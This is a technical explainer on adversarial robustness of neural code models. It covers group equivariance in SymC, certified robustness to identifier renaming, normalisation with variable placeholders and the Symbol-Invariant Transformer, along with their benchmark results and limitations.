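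A certificate guarantees that renaming up to a given number of identifiers won't change the prediction, whichever attack chooses the new names. ENBECOME, the defence by Han and colleagues, computes this number at prediction time and requires no retraining. On defect detection with CodeBERT, it lowered the average success rate of MHM, ALERT and CODA from 42.43% to 9.74%, compared with 27.29% for SPACE. On clone detection, the certificate covered an average of 2.39 renamed identifiers out of 8.20. RNNS replaced an average of 3.55 names in its successful attacks on an undefended CodeBERT clone detector, so many attacks of that size would fall outside the guarantee.

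## What does an equivariant encoder guarantee?

The certificate from Han and colleagues covers a few renamed identifiers in one program at a time. A designer can instead build a network whose answer stays the same under a whole class of changes, whatever weights it learns and however many of these changes an attacker makes. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for source code with a transformer called SymC. Its guarantee covers reordering statements, not renaming variables, but the same mathematics applies to both.

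### Groups, invariance and equivariance

Take a program with three statements:

```
x = 5
y = 6
z = x + y
```

Swapping the first two statements doesn't change what the program computes, and swapping them again restores the original. The swap and the transformation that does nothing therefore form a group. A group is a set of transformations with three properties: carrying out one member after another always gives a member of the set, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. (The formal definition adds associativity, which always holds for transformations carried out in sequence.)

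Write gx for the result of applying the transformation g to x. For a given group, a function f is

- invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every x,
- equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in the group and every x.

The second definition makes sense only if g can also act on the output. An encoder that produces one vector per statement meets this condition, because the swap can exchange the first two vectors just as it exchanges the first two statements.

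Now let r be an equivariant encoder and p an invariant predictor. Then

p(r(gx)) = p(g r(x)), because r is equivariant,
p(g r(x)) = p(r(x)), because p is invariant.

The whole model therefore gives the same answer for gx as for x.

Suppose an equivariant encoder turns the three statements into the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 4). Mean pooling gives (1, 2). After the swap, the encoder produces (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 4), and the mean is still (1, 2). Any predictor that receives only this mean has to give the same answer.

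Mean pooling isn't enough without the equivariant encoder, because the position embeddings in an ordinary transformer can give a moved statement a different vector. If the three vectors after the swap were (0.3, 1.8), (1.5, 0.3) and (1.2, 3.6), their mean would be (1, 1.9), and the prediction could change.

The group must contain only transformations that leave the correct answer unchanged. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a handwritten 6, which is still a 6 after a slight rotation but becomes a 9 after half a turn. Similarly, swapping the statements in `x = 5; x = 6` changes the final value of x from 6 to 5. A transformer without position embeddings is equivariant to every reordering of its tokens, so with mean pooling it could not tell these two programs apart.

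### How SymC keeps track of dependencies

SymC uses a program dependence graph to separate harmless reorderings from harmful ones. Each statement is a node, and an arrow from one statement to another means that the second must stay after the first. Data dependencies arise in three situations:

- A statement reads a value that an earlier one wrote, as `z = x + y` does after `x = 5`.
- A statement overwrites a value that an earlier one read, as in `y = x; x = 6`.
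- Two statements write to the same variable, as in `x = 5; x = 6`.

Control dependencies link a condition to the statements whose execution it decides.

In the three-statement example, an arrow runs from each of the first two statements to the third, so swapping the first two leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged. A rearrangement of the nodes that preserves the pattern of arrows is called an automorphism of the graph, and the automorphisms of any graph form a group.

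An older result also justifies relying on this graph. Horwitz, Prins and Reps proved in *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs* that two programs are strongly equivalent if their dependence graphs are isomorphic, that is, if the graphs' nodes and arrows match one for one.

SymC feeds the graph into attention as a matrix of distances. For each pair of statements, it finds their lowest common ancestor, which is the nearest statement from which arrows lead to both, or one of the two statements themselves if arrows lead from it to the other. It then measures the longest path from that ancestor to each member of the pair. Half of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) use the distance to the first member, and the other half use the distance to the second. In their conference slides, Pei and colleagues give this matrix for the example, with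 the distance to the statement that labels the row:

| | `x = 5` | `y = 6` | `z = x + y` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = 5` | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| `y = 6` | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| `z = x + y` | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An infinity sign means that two statements have no common ancestor. Swapping the first two rows and then the first two columns leaves the matrix unchanged, but swapping the last two rows and columns changes it. The matrix can therefore also be used to tell which reorderings are harmful.

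SymC adds these distances to the usual attention scores before softmax converts them to weights. After the swap, `z = x + y` has the same scores with the same two statements, so their vectors get the same weights in its output. The same holds for every other statement, so the swap reorders the output vectors without changing them. SymC also restarts its position count at every statement, so a statement's position embeddings move with it.

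None of this protects against renaming. If an attacker renames `x` to `argc`, the graph and the distances stay the same, but the name's embedding changes, so the prediction can change too, as in GraphCodeBERT.

### Which reorderings does the guarantee cover?

The paper's theorem covers automorphisms, but many harmless reorderings are not automorphisms. In `x = 5; y = 6; z = x + 1`, the only arrow runs from the first statement to the third. Swapping the first two would turn it into an arrow from the second to the third, which the original graph doesn't have.

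SymC still gives the same answer for this swap because it builds a new graph for every program. In the swapped program, `x = 5` comes second and the arrow to `z = x + 1` starts there, so all the distances move with their statements. In *Geometric Deep Learning*, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) write this kind of invariance as f(PX, PAPᵀ) = f(X, A), where X holds the contents of the nodes, A holds the connections and P rearranges both. SymC's answer therefore stays the same under any reordering, provided the analysis still finds the same dependencies between the same statements.

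Finding the true dependencies would require tracing every possible execution, so SymC uses a faster, inexact static analysis that adds an arrow wherever a dependency is uncertain. Pei and colleagues argue that the extra arrows do no harm. They write that adding arrows to a graph can only enlarge its group of automorphisms, so a network that is equivariant to the larger group is also equivariant to the true one.

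This claim is false, because neither the group of the original graph nor the group of the graph with extra arrows has to contain the other. The program `x = 5; y = 6` has a graph with no arrows, and its group contains the swap and the transformation that does nothing. If the analysis adds an arrow from the first statement to the second, the swap reverses that arrow and is no longer an automorphism, so the group shrinks to a single member. In other cases an extra arrow does enlarge the group. In the earlier program, adding one from `y = 6` to `z = x + 1` makes the swap of the first two statements an automorphism.

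The guarantee therefore applies to the dependencies that the analysis reports, which may include some that the program doesn't have. Pei and colleagues treat any two memory-accessing statements as dependent. If `a` and `b` are separate arrays, the order of `a[0] = 1` and `b[0] = 2` doesn't matter, but the analysis still draws an arrow from the first statement to the second. Swapping them reverses the arrow and changes the distances, so SymC's prediction may change. Pei and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their conservative analysis can miss symmetries, which contradicts the claim that the larger graph covers them all.

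Extra arrows make the guarantee too narrow but not unsafe, because two programs with matching graphs still behave the same if the graph contains every true dependency. A missing arrow could make the guarantee unsafe. If the analysis overlooked the dependency in `x = 5; x = 6`, SymC would be guaranteed to give the same answer for two programs with different results.

Rounding is a smaller limitation. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer can round a sum differently when it adds the terms in a different order. In one test, 0.1% of SymC's predictions changed, which Pei and colleagues attribute to its 16-bit numbers.

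### How do other models respond to reordering?

Pei and colleagues compared SymC with other models on function-name prediction, using methods from 11 Java projects. They kept one project, Hadoop, for testing. SymC had 68.4 million parameters and no pre-training, while several of its competitors were large models that may have seen Hadoop's code in training. Some of the results were:

| Model | F1 before reordering | F1 after | Predictions changed (%) |
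|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0 |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14 |
| CodeLlama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43 |
| code2seq | 25.5 | 24.7 | 61 |
| CodeT5 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 16 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.8 | 20.6 | 31 |
| code2vec | 17.7 | 19.6 | 52 |
| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7 |

(The paper's summary table swaps the last figures for code2vec and code2seq. The version here follows the main results, which agree with the detailed ones in the appendix.)

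SymC's result of zero follows from the proof. Pei and colleagues probably chose the test reorderings with the same dependence analysis that SymC uses. If so, the result doesn't measure how many harmless reorderings that analysis misses.

The changed predictions did little harm to the other models' accuracy. GPT-4 changed 43% of its answers, yet its F1 rose slightly, so it must have gained about as much from some changes as it lost from others. Some of its changes may have nothing to do with the order of statements, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Stability alone is not very useful, since a model that always answered `main` would be perfectly invariant. GGNN rarely changed its predictions, but hardly any of them were right to begin with.

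On defect prediction, reordering changed between 1.3% and 13.5% of the other models' answers. SymC again had the highest F1, at 68.8, followed by UniXcoder at 67.1.

GPT-4 and CodeLlama date from 2023. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, asked newer models whether two Python programs were equivalent. GPT-5.1 was always right when the two programs were identical, but its accuracy on these pairs fell to 90.5% after one to five random edits that preserved behaviour. The edits included renaming variables and rewriting conditions as well as swapping independent statements, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of statement order.

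Chen and colleagues found that reordering code hurt the coding agents they tested less than renaming did. When they reordered functions and classes within files, the share of bugs the agents fixed fell by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, and only the largest of the three drops was statistically significant. However, they reordered only the files involved in the correct fix, while the renaming covered the whole project.

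### What happens without a guarantee?

Pei and colleagues also tested changes that SymC's guarantee doesn't cover. These are the F1 scores before and after each change:

| Change | SymC | CodeLlama | GPT-4 | WizardCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 38.9 → 37.5 | 46.1 → 42.6 | 35.6 → 35.1 | 36.2 → 36.1 |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 37.3 → 35.7 | 41.4 → 39.9 | 31.0 → 30.8 | 37.9 → 36.6 |
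| Flip Boolean variables | 42.1 → 41.2 | 36.0 → 44.7 | 32.9 → 32.3 | 41.4 → 40.6 |
| Add an unused statement | 34.7 → 34.2 | 42.9 → 42.8 | 31.6 → 30.9 | 35.8 → 35.0 |
| Exchange `switch` and `if` | 37.2 → 37.2 | 43.0 → 42.9 | 32.6 → 33.2 | 38.5 → 37.9 |

CodeLlama scored higher than SymC after each of these changes. It still averaged 40.7 to SymC's 37.0 when reordering, SymC's best case, was included as a sixth change. Pei and colleagues attribute CodeLlama's lead to its pre-training on code and ordinary text, which helps when the answers are words. Synonyms also counted as correct in these scores. When the researchers required exact matches, SymC's F1 fell from 37.4 to 30.9.

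Renaming lowered F1 by 1.4 points for SymC, 3.5 for CodeLlama, 0.5 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for WizardCoder, so SymC's invariance to order gave it no clear advantage against renaming.

The changes in this table were not chosen to cause errors. In a harder test, Pei and colleagues used adversarial programs from the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which combines renaming with changes such as inserted dead code:

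| Model | F1 before attack | F1 after | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 52.9 | 47.5 | 26 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 52.6 | 42.9 | 51 |
| CodeT5 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 47 |

SymC was more robust than the other models, but the attack still changed a quarter of its predictions. The attack generated its programs against a different model, a seq2seq network, so an attack that used SymC's own gradients would probably change more.

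### Why keep the early layers equivariant?

Making the network invariant from the first layer, rather than only at the end, would keep the proof valid but discard information the network needs. In the earlier example, mean pooling turned (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 4) into (1, 2). Three copies of (1, 2) have the same mean, so a later layer could not tell the two sets apart. An equivariant layer keeps a vector for each statement, so the next layer can relate the statements to one another.

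Pei and colleagues compared the two designs on predicting which region of memory each instruction in a compiled program uses. With equivariant layers, F1 averaged 0.73 during training, 60.7% higher than the best alternative, which implies that the alternative averaged about 0.45. King and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which premature invariance also reduced the performance of other networks.

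A second experiment on the same task changed only the distance matrix and kept the number of parameters the same. SymC's F1 was 36.4% higher than with ordinary relative positions, which break the equivariance, and 14.5% higher than with a matrix whose entries were all equal. The constant matrix makes the network equivariant to every reordering, including those that change the program's behavior, yet it did better than ordinary positions. About half of SymC's gain over ordinary positions therefore came from discarding the order of instructions, and the other half from encoding the dependencies between them.

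Training is a more flexible alternative to a fixed architecture. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a model that learns to generate valid reorderings of a program's statements. This can teach the model which statements are independent, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same answer for every order.

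### Why inserting dead code does not form a group

DAMP's dead-code attack preserves the program's behaviour, but it doesn't fit this framework. Let g be the transformation that adds `int unused;` to the end of a program. If g belonged to a group, it would have an inverse h with g(h(x)) = x for every program x. But every program g produces ends in `int unused;`, so the equation fails for any x that ends differently.

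Deleting dead code has the opposite problem. The programs `x = 5;` and `x = 5; int unused;` both become `x = 5;`, so the original can't be recovered from the result. Pei and colleagues suggest using a semigroup, which still allows transformations to be applied in sequence but doesn't require inverses. SymC's encoder would also have to change, because an inserted statement adds a vector to the output, and rearranging the existing vectors can't produce a new one.

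Invariance doesn't require a group. If a preprocessor removed every unused declaration, the model's answer would not depend on those declarations. However, the preprocessor would have to recognise them all, and an attacker could hide dead code behind a condition that is always false but hard to analyse.

Renaming is easier to handle in this respect because it can be undone. Pei and colleagues point out that it amounts to permuting the vocabulary, so the two-line proof also applies to encoders built to be equivariant to renaming.

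## Can a model treat variable names as interchangeable, and what does it lose?

The simplest way to make a code model ignore variable names is to remove them before the program reaches the model. A preprocessor numbers the variables in order of appearance and replaces each one with a placeholder such as `VAR1`. The swap function from the first section becomes:

```
void f(int VAR1, int VAR2) {
    int VAR3 = VAR1;
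    VAR1 = VAR2;
    VAR2 = VAR3;
}
```

The result is the same whether the variables were called `a`, `b` and `temp` or `argc`, `x` and `save`. This defence uses the numbering test for alpha-equivalence from the second section. Alpha-equivalent programs become the same text, so any deterministic model gives them the same answer, whatever its architecture or weights.

The preprocessor has to number declarations rather than names. Two loops in one function can each declare their own `i`:

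```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

If the preprocessor gives two declarations of `i` the same placeholder because they share a name, an attacker can change the model's input by renaming only the second `i` to `j`. Numbering the declarations separately makes that renaming have no effect.

Even correct numbering depends on which declarations the program contains and in what order. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds an unused variable at the top:

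| Program | With placeholders | After inserting `int unused;` |
|---|---|---|
| | | `int VAR1;` |
| `int width = 3;` | `int VAR1 = 3;` | `int VAR2 = 3;` |
| `int height = 4;` | `int VAR2 = 4;` | `int VAR3 = 4;` |
| `int area = width * height;` | `int VAR3 = VAR1 * VAR2;` | `int VAR4 = VAR2 * VAR3;` |

All five occurrences of the original variables get a new placeholder. Each placeholder has its own embedding, so one harmless declaration has the same effect on the model's input as renaming every variable. Reordering statements can also change the placeholders. If `height` comes before `width`, the last line becomes `int VAR3 = VAR2 * VAR1;`. Ordered placeholders would therefore break SymC's guarantee for reordered statements.

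Random placeholders avoid this dependence on order, but the same program can then become different text on different runs, and the model's answer may change too. The attacker at least can't control which placeholders the program gets.

### Keeping the common names

Chirkova and Troshin (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, used placeholders for a different purpose, to handle rare identifiers. Large collections of code can contain millions of distinct identifiers, most of them very rare. A common solution was to replace every rare name with the same token, `UNK`. If only `np` and `sin` are common enough to keep, the line `my_y = np.sin(my_x) + my_x` becomes `UNK = np.sin(UNK) + UNK`, and no longer shows which variables are the same. Their method produces `VAR1 = np.sin(VAR2) + VAR2` instead.

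They tested it with a six-layer transformer on Python and JavaScript code. In one task, the model had to find a misused variable and point to the correct one. For example, a function opens the file named in `myfnm` as `myfp`, then calls `myfnm.read()` instead of `myfp.read()`. Replacing both names with `UNK` hides the bug, but giving each name its own placeholder keeps it visible. Placeholders for rare names clearly outperformed `UNK` in this task and in code completion.

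Models that replaced only rare names with placeholders also outperformed models that replaced all names, which suggests that common names contain useful information. In code completion with random placeholders, keeping 10,000 common names instead of 1,000 raised the mean reciprocal rank from 63.35 to 64.77 for Python and from 66.63 to 68.98 for JavaScript. Part of that gain comes from a scoring rule, absent from the bug-finding task, that gave a model no credit for the first occurrence of a name that had become a placeholder.

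This compromise leaves a large gap as a defence, because an attacker can rename `my_x` to any common name and the preprocessor will keep it. STRATA's black-box attack on code2seq used such frequent words. Chirkova and Troshin did not test attacks, since their aim was accuracy.

### The price of a normal form

Numbering variables is an example of normalisation, which converts all equivalent versions of an input into a single normal form. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, analyse what a model loses by this. They treat programs as points in a graph, connecting two if one permitted change turns the first into the second. A model is robust to any sequence of these changes exactly when it gives the same answer for every program in a connected group. Normalisation ensures this by choosing one program from each group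 and training and testing the model only on the chosen programs.

Treating variable names as interchangeable reduces accuracy when members of a group have different correct answers. Suppose 100 functions share a normal form that returns `VAR1 * VAR2`. Sixty are called `area` and have parameters like `width`, and 40 are called `totalCost` and have parameters like `price`. A model that receives only the normal form can name at most 60 correctly, while a model that uses the parameter names might get nearly all 100 right.

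However, that advantage disappears if an attacker can choose any names. A model that answers `totalCost` for some names and `area` for others can be wrong on every function in the group, because the attacker can pick the names that produce the wrong answer. To be right under attack, the model has to give the same answer for all names, so it can get at most 60 right. Wang and colleagues prove that, for reversible changes such as renaming, the best normalised model and the best adversarially trained model are in principle equally accurate under attack. Ignoring names therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary programs, but not against an attacker who can rename freely. If the attacker can change only one variable or must choose natural-looking names, names still provide evidence, and a model that uses them could do better.

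Their experiment used 1,632 C++ files in which 204 programmers had solved the same eight contest problems. The model had to identify the author. An earlier attack on this task used 42 kinds of change, and the normaliser reversed 35 of them, for instance by turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop and removing unused variables. It deliberately left the names alone, because they help to identify the author. These are the accuracies of the LSTM, a recurrent network, in per cent:

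| Test | Normal training | Adversarial training | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Attack with all 42 changes | 0.9 | 25.1 | 71.5 |
| Attack with the seven changes not normalised | 21.1 | 26.2 | 49.9 |

Normalisation lowered accuracy on ordinary programs by about 10 points, even though it kept the names. The last row is the fairest measure of the protection it gave, because that attack used only changes that survive normalisation, including renaming. It lowered accuracy by nearly 29 points. The attack with all 42 changes did less damage, probably because the normaliser reversed many of the changes the search tried.

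The comparison with adversarial training is less fair, because Wang and colleagues trained the model against a much weaker search for adversarial examples. A full search would have taken too long. Even with the weaker search, adversarial training took more than 20 days, while normalising the data took less than 12 hours.

### Changing the network instead

Placeholders still have separate embeddings, so the network has to learn that `VAR1` and `VAR7` play the same kind of role. This can instead be built into the architecture. *Renamer* (Ankner, Renda and Carbin, 2023) introduced a transformer that is invariant to variable renaming, and showed that ordinary transformers don't become invariant by training on tasks where names are irrelevant. On a CPU simulation task, Renamer's error was 24.79% to 52.8% lower than an ordinary transformer's. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (Renda,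 2024) places Renamer in a wider project on neural networks that imitate programs. If the imitated program ignores variable names in its input, a network that does the same has less to learn.

Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, changed only the embeddings. Each name's embedding has two parts. The first is learned, shared by all names, and marks the token as a variable. The second is random and different for each name, so the network can distinguish them. For example, `a` might get (0.6, 0.8, 0.71, −0.71) and `b` (0.6, 0.8, −0.71, −0.71). Training draws new random parts in every pass, so the network can't learn to associate a particular vector with a particular answer.

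A new name needs only a new random part, so the trained network can handle more names than appeared in training. If the random part has five entries, each positive or negative, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible names. Both parts are scaled to the same length so that neither outweighs the other. Without this scaling, accuracy on one test fell from 90.76% to 29.53%.

Random embeddings encourage invariance to renaming but don't guarantee it. Renaming `a` to `b` still changes the vector the network receives, which can change its output. In these experiments, the random parts also stayed fixed during testing, so an attacker could try different names until one produced an error. Drawing new vectors for every input would take that choice away from the attacker, but some draws could still cause errors.

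### Measuring consistency

In these experiments the model's output contains variable names, so a consistent model should change them along with the input. Işık and colleagues measure this with alpha-covariance. They rename the same problem in many ways, collect the model's answers and reverse the renaming in each answer. If n versions of the problem lead to d different answers after this step, then

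alpha-covariance = 1 − (d − 1)/(n − 1).

It is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they are all different.

A model might be asked to find truth values that make the formula "a or b" true. With three letters available, the two variables can be named in six ways. If the model makes the first variable true in five versions and the second variable true in the sixth, reversing the renamings leaves two different answers, so the alpha-covariance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. All six answers are correct, because either variable is enough to make the formula true. Alpha-covariance therefore measures consistency, not accuracy, and a low value doesn't mean that renaming causes errors.

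The tests used logical formulas, not programs. Some were in propositional logic, as in this example. Others were in linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time, and for these the model had to produce a sequence of states that satisfies the formula. On temporal formulas with three to five names, random embeddings had an alpha-covariance of about 98%. An ordinary transformer trained on randomly renamed formulas did slightly better, at about 99%.

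Consistency was much lower on a test set with longer formulas and more names than in training. With ten names, random embeddings scored 28.3% and random renaming 25.6%. But a model trained on formulas with ten names scored only 28.4%, so the low scores come more from the difficulty of the test than from the embeddings.

### One stream per name

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, replace the random vectors with a design that guarantees consistency, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer. It makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each variable name. In the stream for `a`, every `a` becomes one special token, here written `THIS`, and every other variable becomes another, `OTHER`. The remaining tokens stay the same. The formula "a and not b" gives two streams:

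| Stream | Input |
|---|---|
| For `a` | `THIS and not OTHER` |
| For `b` | `OTHER and not THIS` |

The input no longer contains the original names, and the network needs only two embeddings for variables, however many names there are. It then processes every stream with the same weights.

A single stream doesn't contain enough information to distinguish some formulas. In the stream for `a`, the formulas "a and (b or b)" and "a and (b or c)" both become `THIS and (OTHER or OTHER)`. The streams therefore exchange information through a combined view. At an ordinary token such as `and`, the combined view contains the average of that token's vectors over all streams. At an occurrence of `a`, it contains the vector from the stream for `a`. Each stream then attends to the combined view.

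Here is the combination for "a and not b", with one made-up number in place of each vector:

| | `a` | `and` | `not` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream for `a` | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stream for `b` | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Combined view | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Exchanging the two names gives "b and not a". The stream for `b` now has the input `THIS and not OTHER`, which the stream for `a` had before. The weights are the same, so it produces the same numbers, 4, 1, 2 and 0. The stream for `a` now produces 1, 3, 2 and 5. The first token is now `b`, so the combined view takes its first number, 4, from the stream for `b`, and it takes its last number, 5, from the stream for `a`. The averages for `and` and `not` are still 2, so the combined view is unchanged.

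Similarly, in the output, the score for writing `a` next is the score of `THIS` in the stream for `a`, and the score for an ordinary token is its average across the streams. If `THIS` scores 3 in the stream for `a` and 1 in the stream for `b`, the model starts its answer with `a`. Exchanging the two names in the formula also exchanges these scores, so the model starts with `b`, and the answer "a true, b false" becomes "b true, a false".

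The general proof extends this to any number of names. Renaming changes only which name each stream belongs to, and operations within a stream don't depend on the name because all streams share the same weights. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and the vectors at variable positions come from the same streams as before under their new names. Every layer therefore preserves the correspondence between the old and new streams, as do the output scores. This makes the model equivariant to renaming, as defined in the previous section. If a classifier used this design and its labels were ordinary tokens, renaming could not change its prediction.

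Işık and Li tested which connections matter by removing or replacing them. Without the combined view, accuracy on propositional formulas with up to ten names fell from 95.05% to 72.35%. The part of the network that writes the answer also has one stream per name, which normally receives information from the input stream for the same name. When every output stream received the combined view instead, accuracy fell to 28.51%, because the network could no longer match output streams to input streams.

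### Perfect consistency and correct answers

The next table gives results for propositional logic, in per cent. "Fixed order" means that the names in the training answers always first appeared in the same order, which tempts a model to rely on particular names:

| Model | Training data | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance, 3 names | Alpha-covariance, 5 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Normal | 95.62 | 95.70 | 76.02 |
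| Ordinary transformer | Fixed order | 41.57 | 14.96 | 10.65 |
| Random renaming in training | Fixed order | 93.85 | 99.56 | 93.23 |
| Random embeddings | Fixed order | 93.25 | 99.23 | 92.98 |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | Fixed order | 98.03 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not trained for the task | 99.73 | 42.97 | 1.03 |

The alpha-covariance of 100% follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation is correct. The accuracy results are more informative. The new model gave more correct answers than the ordinary transformer trained on normal data. Names carry no information in these formulas, so the new model lost nothing by ignoring them and had less to learn. With only a tenth of the normal training data, it was right 70.43% of the time, compared with 63.26% for the ordinary transformer.

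GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent when formulas had five names. Five names give 120 versions of each formula, so an alpha-covariance of 1.03% means the model gave about 119 different answers per formula on average. Most formulas have many valid answers, so a model can be inconsistent and still nearly always right. Işık and Li measured correctness on 3,000 formulas with the model's reasoning turned on, but consistency on 100 formulas with it turned off.

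The order in which GPT-5.2 listed the variables may have lowered its consistency further. Alpha-covariance compares answers as sequences, so the same truth values in a different order could count as a different answer. In that case, a model that always listed all five variables alphabetically would give 120 different answers after reversing the renamings, even if it chose the same values every time. So the 1.03% isn't evidence that an attacker could make GPT-5.2 fail by renaming variables. Perfect consistency doesn't ensure correctness either, because if the Symbol-Invariant Transformer gets a formula wrong, it gets every renamed version wrong too.

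The design helped most when the test formulas had more names than the training formulas. After training on at most five names and testing on up to ten, it solved 95.05% of propositional formulas correctly, compared with 77.70% for random embeddings. On temporal formulas the two scored about the same, at 90.47% and 90.76%. Işık and Li suggest that temporal formulas are difficult mainly because they require reasoning about time, and that they depend less on relations between variables.

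These models have about three million parameters, compared with 125 million in CodeBERT, and their formulas have at most 50 tokens. None of the experiments shows how well the design would detect bugs or classify programs.

### What it would cost on programs

Each name adds a stream, and attention compares every pair of tokens within each stream. For a function with 500 tokens and 20 variables, this takes 20 × 500² = 5 million comparisons per attention step, compared with 250,000 in an ordinary transformer. Işık and Li tested at most ten names. The average time per formula rose from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds, and memory use rose from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes between five and ten names. They consider the method too resource-intensive for programs with hundreds of local variables.

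Dropping some of the streams would save computation, but the rule for choosing them must not depend on the variables' names, or the guarantee fails. The model could drop the variables that occur least often. If it dropped those that come last in the alphabet, an attacker could control which ones get dropped by renaming variables.

The model also can't invent a variable, because it can write only names that have a stream, and the streams come from the input. This doesn't matter for truth values, but a model that completes a program often needs a new variable for an intermediate result. Işık and Li suggest reserving spare streams for this. The restriction applies only to interchangeable names, so a model could still output an ordinary word such as `swap` as a function's name.

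Someone also has to specify which tokens are interchangeable. In a logic formula, these are the letters. In a program, `fits` can be a local variable in one place and a module in another, so the model would need the scope analysis from the second section to build the streams. It would also need to treat each variable as a single symbol, whereas most current code models split names into several tokens.

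An existing model can be converted, at least on a small scale. Işık and Li took an ordinary transformer trained on formulas, reused its embeddings for `a` and `b` as the embeddings for `THIS` and `OTHER`, kept all its other weights and trained it a little further. They left out the combined view, which would have required new weights. On propositional formulas with up to five names, accuracy fell from 95.57% before the conversion to 90.55% after it and five passes through the training data. On temporal formulas, it fell from 97.96% to 95.12%. Random embeddings, by contrast, require training from scratch.

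A model that treats names as interchangeable mainly loses the information in them. Işık and colleagues give the example of `electricity_bill` and `water_bill`, which could be swapped in some programs without changing what the programs compute. A model that ignores names can detect that a program adds two numbers, but not that the numbers are household bills. In principle, it does not need that information to predict a program's output or find a use of freed memory. But names are some of the best evidence for summarizing code, naming methods and searching code. The large language models, for example, wrote worse summaries of renamed classes.

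### What an attacker can still change

A model that is invariant to renaming variables can still be misled in other ways:

- Names outside the interchangeable set still have ordinary embeddings. If the set contains only local variables, an attacker can wrap a library call in a new function and give that function a misleading name.
- Comments and strings can contain the same misleading words that the attacker can no longer put into variable names. The simplest remedy for comments is to delete them, but the model then loses the information in honest comments too.
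- Inserted code changes the input even if it never runs. In the Symbol-Invariant Transformer, an unused variable also adds a stream. The number for `and` in the earlier example was the average of 1 and 3. If a third stream contributed 5, the average would rise from 2 to 3.
- Reordering independent statements changes the positions of their tokens, which the network uses.

These gaps matter because attacks can succeed without renaming anything. When CODA and Strike changed only a program's structure, they succeeded in 26% to 38% of cases on average, depending on the victim model. But those models used names, so the rates could be higher or lower for a model that ignores them.

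A single model could in principle combine protection against renaming with SymC's protection against reordering. Renaming swaps whole streams, while reordering moves statements the same way within every stream, and averaging over streams is compatible with both. Neither project has built such a model.
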